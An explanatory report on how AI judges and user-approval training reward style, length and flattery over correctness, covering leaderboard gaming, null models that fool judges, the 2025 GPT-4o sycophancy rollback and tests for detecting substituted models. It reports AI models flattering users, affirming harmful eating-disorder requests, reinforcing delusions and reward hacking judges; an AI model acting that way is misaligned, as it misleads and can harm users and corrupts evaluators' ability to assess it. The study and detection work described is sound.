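In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested how much weight AI judges give to style compared with accuracy. They changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge gave separate verdicts on five qualities as well as an overall one. They then measured the correlation between models' scores for each quality and their overall scores. Averaged across four judges, it was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

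The close match between style and overall score is hard to interpret, because the same judge gave both verdicts and may have treated "style" as another word for general quality. Correctness also followed the overall score closely.

In their second, more informative experiment, they took the answers of their top-scoring model, Magpie+DPO (a version of Llama 3 8B), altered every answer in the same way and had the judge score them again.

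| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The researchers introduced the factual errors themselves. GPT-4o mini did the other rewriting, with instructions not to change the facts. A model that got something important wrong in every answer lost far less of its score than one whose answers were correct but brief.

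The changes differed in size, since altering one fact leaves most of a long answer intact while compressing it affects the whole answer. Few people would want a chatbot that is always sarcastic. Feuer and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini as the judge in this experiment to save money, and the standard judge might have penalized errors more. But most users would rather have a short correct answer than a long one with an important mistake, and this judge scored the long one higher.

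Despite its small size, Magpie+DPO had ranked above a GPT-4 model. Feuer and colleagues describe Magpie+DPO's answers as "verbose, didactic, blandly polite" and call the result "stylistic reward hacking". In another test, they replaced Arena-Hard's carefully chosen prompts with questions from non-technical internet forums, including one about history. The ranking hardly changed, which suggests that the scores depend only modestly on a model's knowledge of a subject.

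Arena-Hard's correlation was 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests that have known answers. The two collections had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. Arena's correlations were somewhat higher than Arena-Hard's, at 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench. These figures are very uncertain because they come from only eight leading models. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about -0.4 to 0.9.

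### One answer to every question

A developer could in principle get a high score without answering the questions. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models" that return the same text for every prompt. Their best one matched or beat every verified result on the three boards.

| Board | Constant answer | Best verified model before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
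| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers developed the answer without the benchmarks' own prompts, so keeping those prompts secret would not have prevented this. Human judges would have given the answer a win rate of zero.

This result reflects the judge's vulnerability to manipulation more than its taste in answers. The constant answer worked by making the judge misread what it was comparing, whereas constant answers containing only self-praise won less than 1% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Correcting for style can't fix such an error, and the length correction actually raised the answer's win rate from 76.9% by almost 10 points because the text was short.

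Anyone who looked at the submitted answers would notice this cheat immediately. Zheng, Pang and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and warn that a determined developer could make a subtler one. They don't claim that any released model uses such a trick.

### Released models that did well with AI judges

When AlpacaEval began correcting for length, three open models whose developers had used PairRM, a small model that picks the better of two answers, each fell eight places. One of them, from Snorkel, wrote answers more than twice as long as those of the June 2023 GPT-4. Before the correction, it scored 34.9% and GPT-4 scored 15.8%. Afterwards, both scored about 30%. On Arena-Hard's more difficult prompts, a version of the Snorkel model scored 20.7 and GPT-4 scored 37.9.

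*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* notes that this pattern is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length. It doesn't show that their developers meant to.

Starling-7B is another small open model, trained on feedback from AI instead of people. Its second version scored 23.0 on Arena-Hard, nearly level with a GPT-3.5 Turbo model at 23.3, but Starling's answers were about 60% longer. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, style control raised that GPT-3.5 model's score by 10 points, so it would probably have widened the gap between the two models.

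Length cannot explain every surprising result. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a preference-training method that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, so that an answer does not gain simply by being long. A version of Llama 3 8B trained this way reached 44.7% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, above the 40.4% of Claude 3 Opus, a much more capable model. Its win rate without the length correction was lower, at 40.5%, so it had not won through length. On Arena-Hard it scored only 33.8, while Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4. The small model may have been good at AlpacaEval's relatively simple prompts, or it may have suited the judge in some other way.

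The best-documented case is Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which the chip company NVIDIA made from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in October 2024. NVIDIA announced in the model card, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct-HF*, that it ranked first on all three boards, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the model it started from.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Nemotron 70B |
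|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 55.7 | 85.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 38.1% | 57.6% |
| MT-Bench | 8.22 | 8.98 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 91.6% | 90.9% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 80.5% | 83.5% |

Nemotron gained 29 points on Arena-Hard, where more than half the prompts are about coding, but solved only about five more of HumanEval's 164 problems. HumanEval checks whether a short program works, while Arena-Hard also covers explanations and advice. Even so, passing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Arena-Hard would suggest a much bigger improvement in ability than the other three tests detected. The Cohere model that researchers trained on Arena data showed a similar contrast between Arena-Hard and MMLU.

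NVIDIA trained Nemotron using a reward model's scores, not directly on an AI judge's verdicts. Wang and colleagues trained the reward model on about 6,800 pairs of answers that people had compared with instructions to focus on substance. They then had Llama write four answers to each prompt and trained it to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. They also saved a copy of the model every five training steps and used MT-Bench, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, to help choose the final one. This is a form of best-of-N selection on one of the leaderboards that NVIDIA later cited.

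Nemotron's answers to MT-Bench were 27% longer than Llama's. Wang and colleagues argue that Nemotron's high length-controlled score suggests the extra text was meaningful, and one of their examples supports this. When they asked eight other models how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", all of them answered two. Nemotron went through the word letter by letter and correctly answered three. It also opened with "A sweet question!" and put the result in bold. A judge could have preferred Nemotron's answer because it was longer, friendlier, more formatted or correct.

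On 24 October, Nemotron ranked ninth in Arena's human voting, with a score of 1,267. With style control, it ranked 26th. So people liked it too, though less than the AI judges did, and much of its appeal seems to have come from length and formatting.

Wang and colleagues warn that GPT-4 Turbo, the judge on all three boards, was generally considered weaker than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and so might be unable to assess those models' answers properly. In its model card, NVIDIA describes Nemotron as a demonstration of techniques for improving helpfulness, not a model tuned for fields such as maths.

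### The boards in 2026

Arena-Hard now has a second version with 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, the judges are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, and the benchmark offers style control. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page gives 1 May 2025 as the date of the dataset's last update, so even the newer judges are more than a year old.

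Researchers who work on post-training and AI judges still use or cite these boards. *FairJudge* (2026) describes MT-Bench as an established way to evaluate models at scale. But the boards predict Arena's ranking less well than they once did. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared them with Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models and found a correlation of 0.905 for Arena-Hard and 0.761 for AlpacaEval.

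Correcting for length or style had improved the correlations in 2024, but it no longer did. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.746 and style-controlled Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.882, both slightly below the uncorrected versions, though the differences are small for a sample of 23 models. Developers may have learned to satisfy the judges in ways that the corrections miss, or the newer models may simply be harder to tell apart.

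Newer judges' preferences also don't exactly match people's. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven AI judges with Arena voters and found that all seven responded differently from people to an answer's length, bold text and how engaging it was. The differences were smallest for GPT-4.1 but still statistically clear. A model tuned to please one of these judges may therefore not please people to the same degree.

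Nemotron lost most of its advantage on Arena-Hard's second version. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists its score without style control as 8.7 on the hard prompts, almost the same as the 8.9 of Qwen2.5-72B, an open model of similar size. It still leads Qwen on creative writing, 31.8 to 12.3. Its style may count for more there, since a story has no correct answer. The public Llama 4 Maverick scores 12.5 on the hard prompts and 9.5 on creative writing.

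The same study trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to win the approval of an AI judge that reasons before giving its verdict. The trained model came first on both parts of the new Arena-Hard, again without style control. It scored 97.2% on the hard prompts and 99.2% on creative writing, where OpenAI's o3 was second with 89.3%. The original Llama 3.1 8B had scored 21.3 on the first version of Arena-Hard.

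The model must have learned to write answers that AI judges overrate, because training a model of that size on a judge's opinions would not make it better than o3 at difficult technical problems. The judge used in training was a small Qwen model, not one of Arena-Hard's usual judges, so developers may be able to tune a model for a leaderboard without access to the leaderboard's own judge. The training method also matters. A second Llama, trained with a judge that graded answers one at a time instead of comparing them, scored 85.6% on creative writing but only 34.4% on the hard prompts.

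## Emoji, warmth and flattery in ChatGPT releases

A company with a popular chatbot can tune it for people's quick approval without a leaderboard or an AI judge, because its own users rate the answers. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI also tracks how often they return. In April 2025, about three weeks after Meta released Llama 4, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had done well on these measures. It flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

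### Training on users' reactions

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of two accounts the company published afterwards, gives the fullest explanation. The scores that guide ChatGPT's post-training combine several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The weight of each signal affects how the model ends up behaving. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but a simple weighted average illustrates the problem:

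```
reward = (1 - w) × main signal + w × user approval
```

Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. In this invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has a weight of 0.2, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The two answers tie at a weight of one third, so a modest change in the weights can reverse what the model learns.

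User approval is still worth measuring. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people often rate an answer right after reading it, before they can know whether the advice was good.

OpenAI runs A/B tests on promising versions of ChatGPT, giving different versions to random groups of users. It compares the groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between two answers shown side by side, and how they use the chatbot. These tests are a weak safeguard if training has already rewarded the model for users' approval, because they mostly measure approval again.

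Bharadwaj and colleagues found no clear preference for flattery among the people in their study, but people may be drawn more to agreement than to praise. Findeis and colleagues had an AI model label which of two Arena answers agreed more with a user who was wrong. The label applied to about 5% of pairs, and in those pairs voters chose the agreeing answer nearly two-thirds of the time. In MultiPref, where several people judged the same pairs and so mostly read answers to other people's prompts, the judges chose the agreeing answer about a third of the time.

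This may be because agreement appeals most to the person who made the mistake. But MultiPref's judges favoured compliments more than Arena's voters did, and the two sets of prompts also differ. Still, ChatGPT's users, like Arena's, rate answers to their own questions.

### The update of 25 April 2025

OpenAI usually tests many small changes separately and then combines the promising ones. It released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year.

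The April 2025 update combined changes meant to better use user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory seemed to make the flattery worse in some conversations, although OpenAI has no evidence of a general effect.

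Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The A/B test that followed was best-of-N selection with ChatGPT's users in place of Arena's voters. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, which the company came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

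Results also looked good in OpenAI's offline tests, which measure things like maths, coding and chat performance before any user sees the model. None of the tests in its release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

Only people who had talked to the model at length warned about it. Before each release, OpenAI's in-house experts do what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users excessively. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

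OpenAI describes a much less clear warning than the employees do. It says that some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both accounts can be true if the team discussed sycophancy outside the formal tests.

OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

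Users complained immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that ChatGPT also wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

On Sunday night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Nolan (2025) reported on the complaints on Tuesday in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*. By then, OpenAI was promising a fix "asap".

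OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A person may enjoy hearing that a business idea is brilliant but later regret investing in it. A rating given that day would miss the regret, as would an Arena vote.

The rollback did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Altman admitted that ChatGPT had become "too sycophant-y and annoying" over its last couple of updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of those updates was the restored version, released in late March and known internally as GG. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding.

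OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

The evidence in this case comes from OpenAI itself, whereas the suspected cases on Arena rest on guesses from a model's style. OpenAI says that it trained on users' approval, that approval can favour agreeable answers, and that it chose the update because users liked it. There is no sign that it wanted the model to flatter them.

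### Attachment and harm

An agreeable chatbot could also harm people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and convinced a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, sued OpenAI. He had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before taking his life that April. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

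The version withdrawn in April was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of this. Altman had already begun receiving strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The cases also don't show how common such crises are, or how many of these people would have had one anyway.

After replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that another 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures don't measure harm from GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI took the sample after the change and has not published comparable figures from before it.

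In late 2024, OpenAI and MIT studied attachment more directly by analysing survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruiting 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab adds that people who saw the chatbot as a friend, or who tended to become attached in relationships, were more likely to experience negative effects. It calls these findings correlations, so lonely people may simply have used ChatGPT more. The study finished before the most flattering versions came out.

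The results are still awkward for OpenAI, which judges versions of ChatGPT by how often people return. It treated frequent use as a sign of success in its A/B test, although its study with MIT had found it to be a sign of trouble. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, defended the measure by saying that people return because ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is surely true of many people, but a return rate does not distinguish them from people who have become dependent.

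### The cooler GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the same time. Willison noted that the older models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5. Many users protested. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes people mourning models they had used as therapists, friends and romantic partners. Altman soon promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again.

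People had other reasons to be angry. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) lists complaints that GPT-5 was slower, allowed fewer prompts and gave shorter, less engaging answers. Some subscribers told OpenAI that they used GPT-4o for creative work and needed time to switch. According to TechRadar, users first found GPT-5 both robotic and sycophantic compared with GPT-4o. So the protest was partly a demand for warmth, but it doesn't clearly show that users wanted flattery.

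Others welcomed the change. A Vice reviewer who tests chatbots for work wanted answers without the attempt at friendship, and noticed "an immediate improvement" once ChatGPT became less fawning.

Complaints are also a poor guide to how many people hold each view. In April, users in the A/B tests had liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. In August, the most vocal users wanted a warmer model back, while users content with GPT-5 had little reason to post.

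Altman quickly promised to make GPT-5 warmer. By October, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman wrote that ChatGPT could become friendlier again because OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

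### GPT-5.1 and a choice of personalities

On 12 November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1, whose faster version it described as "warmer by default". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) compares how GPT-5 and the new model answer a user who asks for relaxation tips. GPT-5 goes straight to a list, while GPT-5.1 first writes "I've got you, Ron" and says the stress is normal. Their advice is similar, and both answers put emoji in the headings.

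In another example, a user who spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 says most people probably didn't, then suggests keeping a stain remover and a spare top at work. GPT-5.1 drops the practical advice and adds that colleagues "probably respected that you powered through", though the user had said nothing to support this. This small kindness resembles Grok 4.1's assurance to the grieving cat owner. OpenAI chose this example to advertise GPT-5.1.

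OpenAI also expanded ChatGPT's personality settings. Users could now choose from eight styles:

- Default
- Professional
- Friendly
- Candid
- Quirky
- Efficient
- Nerdy
- Cynical

Some users also received experimental controls for warmth, conciseness and emoji frequency. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI executive Fidji Simo as saying that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs" and that the model's capabilities are the same in every style.

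The style settings address a weakness of choosing one version by average approval. If 60% of users prefer a warm answer and 40% a plain one, an A/B test selects the warm version for everybody. The settings let both groups have the style they prefer. However, they don't protect people who prefer a flattering chatbot and are harmed by it, and many people never change a default.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that feedback about the model's warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. It could also still amount to hundreds of thousands of people, given how many use ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described users "revolting" over the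 plan, partly because they found the newer model cold.

OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, although developers could still use GPT-4o through its API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release.

OpenAI adjusted the tone again in mid-March, when it updated GPT-5.3 Instant's personality to reduce teaser-style phrasing, TechRadar reports. Altman also publicly agreed with a user who said the new GPT-5.4's most distinguishing characteristic was its humanity.

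### How much ChatGPT's personality changed

Findeis and colleagues measured how much the default personalities of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini changed over about a year. They gave ten models the same 500 Arena prompts and had an AI model compare each answer with one from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. For each of 40 traits, they calculated a strength between -1 and 1, where a positive number means the model showed the trait more than that version of GPT-4o did. They then took the largest gap in strength between any two models in the same family.

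| Trait | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and italic text | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Length | 1.08 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Structured formatting | 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Compliments to the user | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Average of all 40 traits | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

On average, ChatGPT's personality changed twice as much as either of the other two, even though its three models (GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.3) were released closer together. Its largest changes were in length and layout. GPT-5 used far more bold and italic text than GPT-4o, and GPT-5.1 used far less. Emoji use changed by only 0.12.

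Gemini changed more than ChatGPT in how often it complimented users. Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users much more often than GPT-4o, with a strength of 0.55, and Gemini 3 Pro returned to about GPT-4o's level. The result for friendliness is less certain because it depends on which AI model labels the responses. The table uses labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Claude Haiku 4.5 did the labelling instead, ChatGPT's change in friendliness was 0.61 and Gemini's was 0.30.

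The individual scores don't match what people said about the models. GPT-5, which users called cold, scored 0.26 higher than GPT-4o on friendliness. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI called warmer, scored 0.18 lower than GPT-4o. Both labelling models agreed on the direction of these differences.

The comparison may have missed the warmth that people cared about. Its baseline was the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but the users who protested in August 2025 had been talking to a later one. Most Arena prompts are also unlike a long personal conversation with a chatbot that remembers the user. GPT-5.1's answers were much shorter too, which left less room for friendly remarks. But at least on ordinary questions, GPT-5.1 is not "warmer by default".

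### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors as a side effect of OpenAI's attempt to offer several personalities.

After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. It found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when users and employees noticed a bigger one.

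Answers to people who had chosen the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Their rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. The Nerdy system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained some of the difference.

OpenAI then compared answers the model had written to the same tasks during training. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin", although nobody had asked for those words. The signal also favoured other playful language.

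OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, but as training continued, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made goblin mentions more common, some of the model's answers were used in later training, and those answers made the mentions more common still. It found many mentions of goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5, and too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

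OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5, which had already started training, still used those words. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that, as a stopgap, OpenAI twice instructed GPT-5.5 in the system prompt for Codex, its coding agent, not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

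Extra mentions of goblins are harmless, but the same process could spread flattery or padding. A developer that rewards an engaging style for one purpose, such as a special chat version or an optional personality, may find that style in answers where nobody wanted it. The style is also harder to notice than goblins because no single word identifies it.

### GPT-6 and the use of names

The GPT-6 models again changed how ChatGPT presents its answers, as Wheatley (2026) reported in October 2026 in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*. A few days later, the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus wrote in *Egy korszak véget ér* that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on ChatGPT contradicting users when they are wrong. An A/B test that measures quick approval could easily favour the new presentation and count against the contradictions.

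By December, users were complaining that ChatGPT had become less personal, and some said it no longer used their names unless asked. Keverenge (2026) reported in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* on 8 December that OpenAI was rolling out a fix. The company admitted that it had overcorrected when it instructed an earlier model to use names less often. Thirteen months earlier, OpenAI's first example of a warmer ChatGPT had included the user's name ("I've got you, Ron").

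## How a tuned variant is detected

OpenAI explained publicly how it came to release a flattering chatbot, but most developers explain less, so outsiders have to work out for themselves whether the model on a leaderboard is the one people can use. In 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* pointed out that Arena did not guarantee that the two were the same. Checks range from reading an announcement to querying a model hundreds of times.

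### Small print and side-by-side answers

The easiest check, which anyone can do, is to read the model's launch announcement and the name of its leaderboard entry. For Maverick, both contained the word "experimental". A disclosure is conclusive because the developer has admitted that the versions differ, but this check can't detect a variant that the developer doesn't disclose.

The next step is to ask the ranked model and the public one the same questions. Any difference in style shows up quickly. In an example from Findeis and colleagues, several models correctly explain what HTTP stands for, but GPT-5.5 is brief while the Claude and Mistral models use more bold text and emoji.

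A few pairs of answers are weak evidence of a tuned variant. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so a single version can answer the same question in different ways. A new system prompt or a faulty host can also change how a model behaves, even if its weights stay the same.

### Ranks and scores

Anyone with a leaderboard's votes and answers can measure how far a model falls under style control. The experimental Maverick, for example, fell from second place to fifth. A drop like this doesn't show whether a model was specially tuned or simply formats heavily, and a model tuned for a feature that style control doesn't correct for would avoid it.

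If the operator cooperates, the public version can have its own entry. The result is a second score, which for Maverick was 144 points lower. A smaller gap could be luck. If each version has n votes, the typical error in the gap between them is roughly

```
standard error of the gap ≈ √2 × 347 / √n
```

If two identical models have 3,000 votes each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 9 points, so a gap of more than 18 would be unusual. With 500 votes each, a gap would have to exceed about 43 points to be as unusual.

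If voters like two different versions equally, separate scores won't show that the versions differ. A gap in scores can also be misleading, since a badly hosted public copy would lose votes for reasons unrelated to tuning.

### Matched prompts

Findeis and colleagues built Feedback Forensics to find out what voters were reacting to, which a score gap doesn't show. The toolkit compares two models' answers to the same prompts. They paired the experimental Maverick's answers from the released battles with the public model's. For each of 40 traits, an AI annotator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marked which answer in the pair showed more of the trait, or that the trait did not apply.

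The toolkit turns these marks into a strength for each trait, the same measure that Findeis and colleagues used for voters' preferences:

```
strength = κ × relevance
κ = (agreement - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5)
```

Here relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator picked an answer, and agreement is the share of those picks that went to the model under study. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, scaled so that perfect agreement is 1. Chance agreement is 0.5 because the annotator sees the answers in random order.

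Suppose there are 200 pairs of answers, and the annotator finds that one answer compliments the user more in 150 of them. The more complimentary answer comes from the Arena version in 144 of those pairs and from the public version in 6. Agreement is 144/150, or 0.96, so κ is 0.92. Relevance is 150/200, or 0.75, and the strength is 0.92 × 0.75 = 0.69. Strength also equals the Arena version's lead as a share of all pairs, which is (144 − 6)/200 = 0.69.

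The real results were more extreme:

| Trait | Strength in the Arena version, compared with the public one |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Compliments the user more | 0.92 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | -0.14 |
| More formal | -0.37 |
| More concise | -0.75 |

A strength of 0.92 means the Arena version was more complimentary in at least 92% of pairs. The figures for conciseness and verbosity are not exact opposites, probably because the annotator more often decided that conciseness did not apply.

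Findeis and colleagues compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models with GPT-4o. The largest strength in either direction was 0.85 for verbosity, 0.71 for bold and italic text, 0.55 for compliments and 0.36 for enthusiasm. The two models named Maverick differed from each other by more than this on all four traits. The two comparisons used different prompts, so their results can be compared only roughly.

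The annotator is more reliable for some traits than for others. Two researchers labelled 101 pairs of answers without seeing the annotator's choices. When the researchers and the annotator both thought a trait applied, they picked the same answer 88% of the time on average, and the two researchers agreed with each other equally often. Their agreement with the annotator was 95% for verbosity but only 64% for factual correctness. Feedback Forensics is therefore good evidence that the experimental Maverick wrote more, but would be poor evidence about which version was more accurate.

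The method requires the ranked version's answers, which outsiders had only because Arena published them. It also can't distinguish a change in training from a change in the system prompt.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An endpoint is the address through which software sends prompts to a model. Researchers have designed statistical tests to catch resellers whose endpoints serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. A leaderboard operator could use the same kind of test to compare the endpoint a developer provides for ranking with the developer's public endpoint.

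*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses simple choices, such as picking a number or colour from a list. Models tend to favour certain answers even when they should choose at random, and the favourites differ between models. The tester asks a trusted endpoint five such questions 1,000 times each and records how often it gives each answer. The tester asks the suspect endpoint each question 50 times.

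A chi-squared test then gives a p-value for each question, the probability of a difference at least this large if both endpoints behaved identically. The test combines the five p-values:

```
T = average of tan[π × (0.5 - p)]
combined p = 0.5 - arctan(T) / π
```

This gives a very small p-value a lot of weight. If four of the five questions show nothing unusual, with p = 0.5, each contributes 0. If the fifth has p = 0.001, it contributes about 318, so T is about 64 and the combined p is 0.005. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so one question is enough to flag the endpoint.

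Miao and colleagues tried the test on 16 models, with each one posing as every other. They report overall accuracy for four of the advertised models, all above 99.5%. Only one in sixteen of the cases behind each average was an honest endpoint, so these figures mostly measure how well the test catches swaps. An audit cost less than 5 cents. At a 5% false-alarm rate, testing the 243 public models covered by *The Leaderboard Illusion* would wrongly flag about 12 even if every developer were honest. The operator would therefore need to repeat the test before accusing anyone.

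The test also reacts to changes in settings. When Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed its instructions or the randomness of its answers, the test often flagged it. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under the largest changes, which included giving it a persona. Such a flag is a false alarm for a reseller's customer, but it may be useful to a leaderboard, because if a system prompt makes a model more charming, voters are also judging something the public doesn't get. The test can't show whether the model or its settings changed.

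A dishonest operator could defeat it by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the first token of their answers. Testing 165 models this way cost less than $35. With about 120 queries, the equal error rate was 10.6%, meaning the test wrongly flagged that share of honest endpoints and missed the same share of swaps. The full set of questions reduced the rate to 7.3%.

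*API-TAIL* (2026) works on ordinary answers but requires the advertised model's weights. The tester uses them to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

```
z = (total surprise - expected surprise) / standard deviation
```

Honest hosts use different settings, which can shift the scores of a whole batch. The test therefore adjusts the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, until the batch's average score is close to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many high scores suggest that another model wrote some of the text.

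The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when Qwen3.6-27B stood in for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, under ordinary user settings, catching the swap 69% of the time through one host and never through another.

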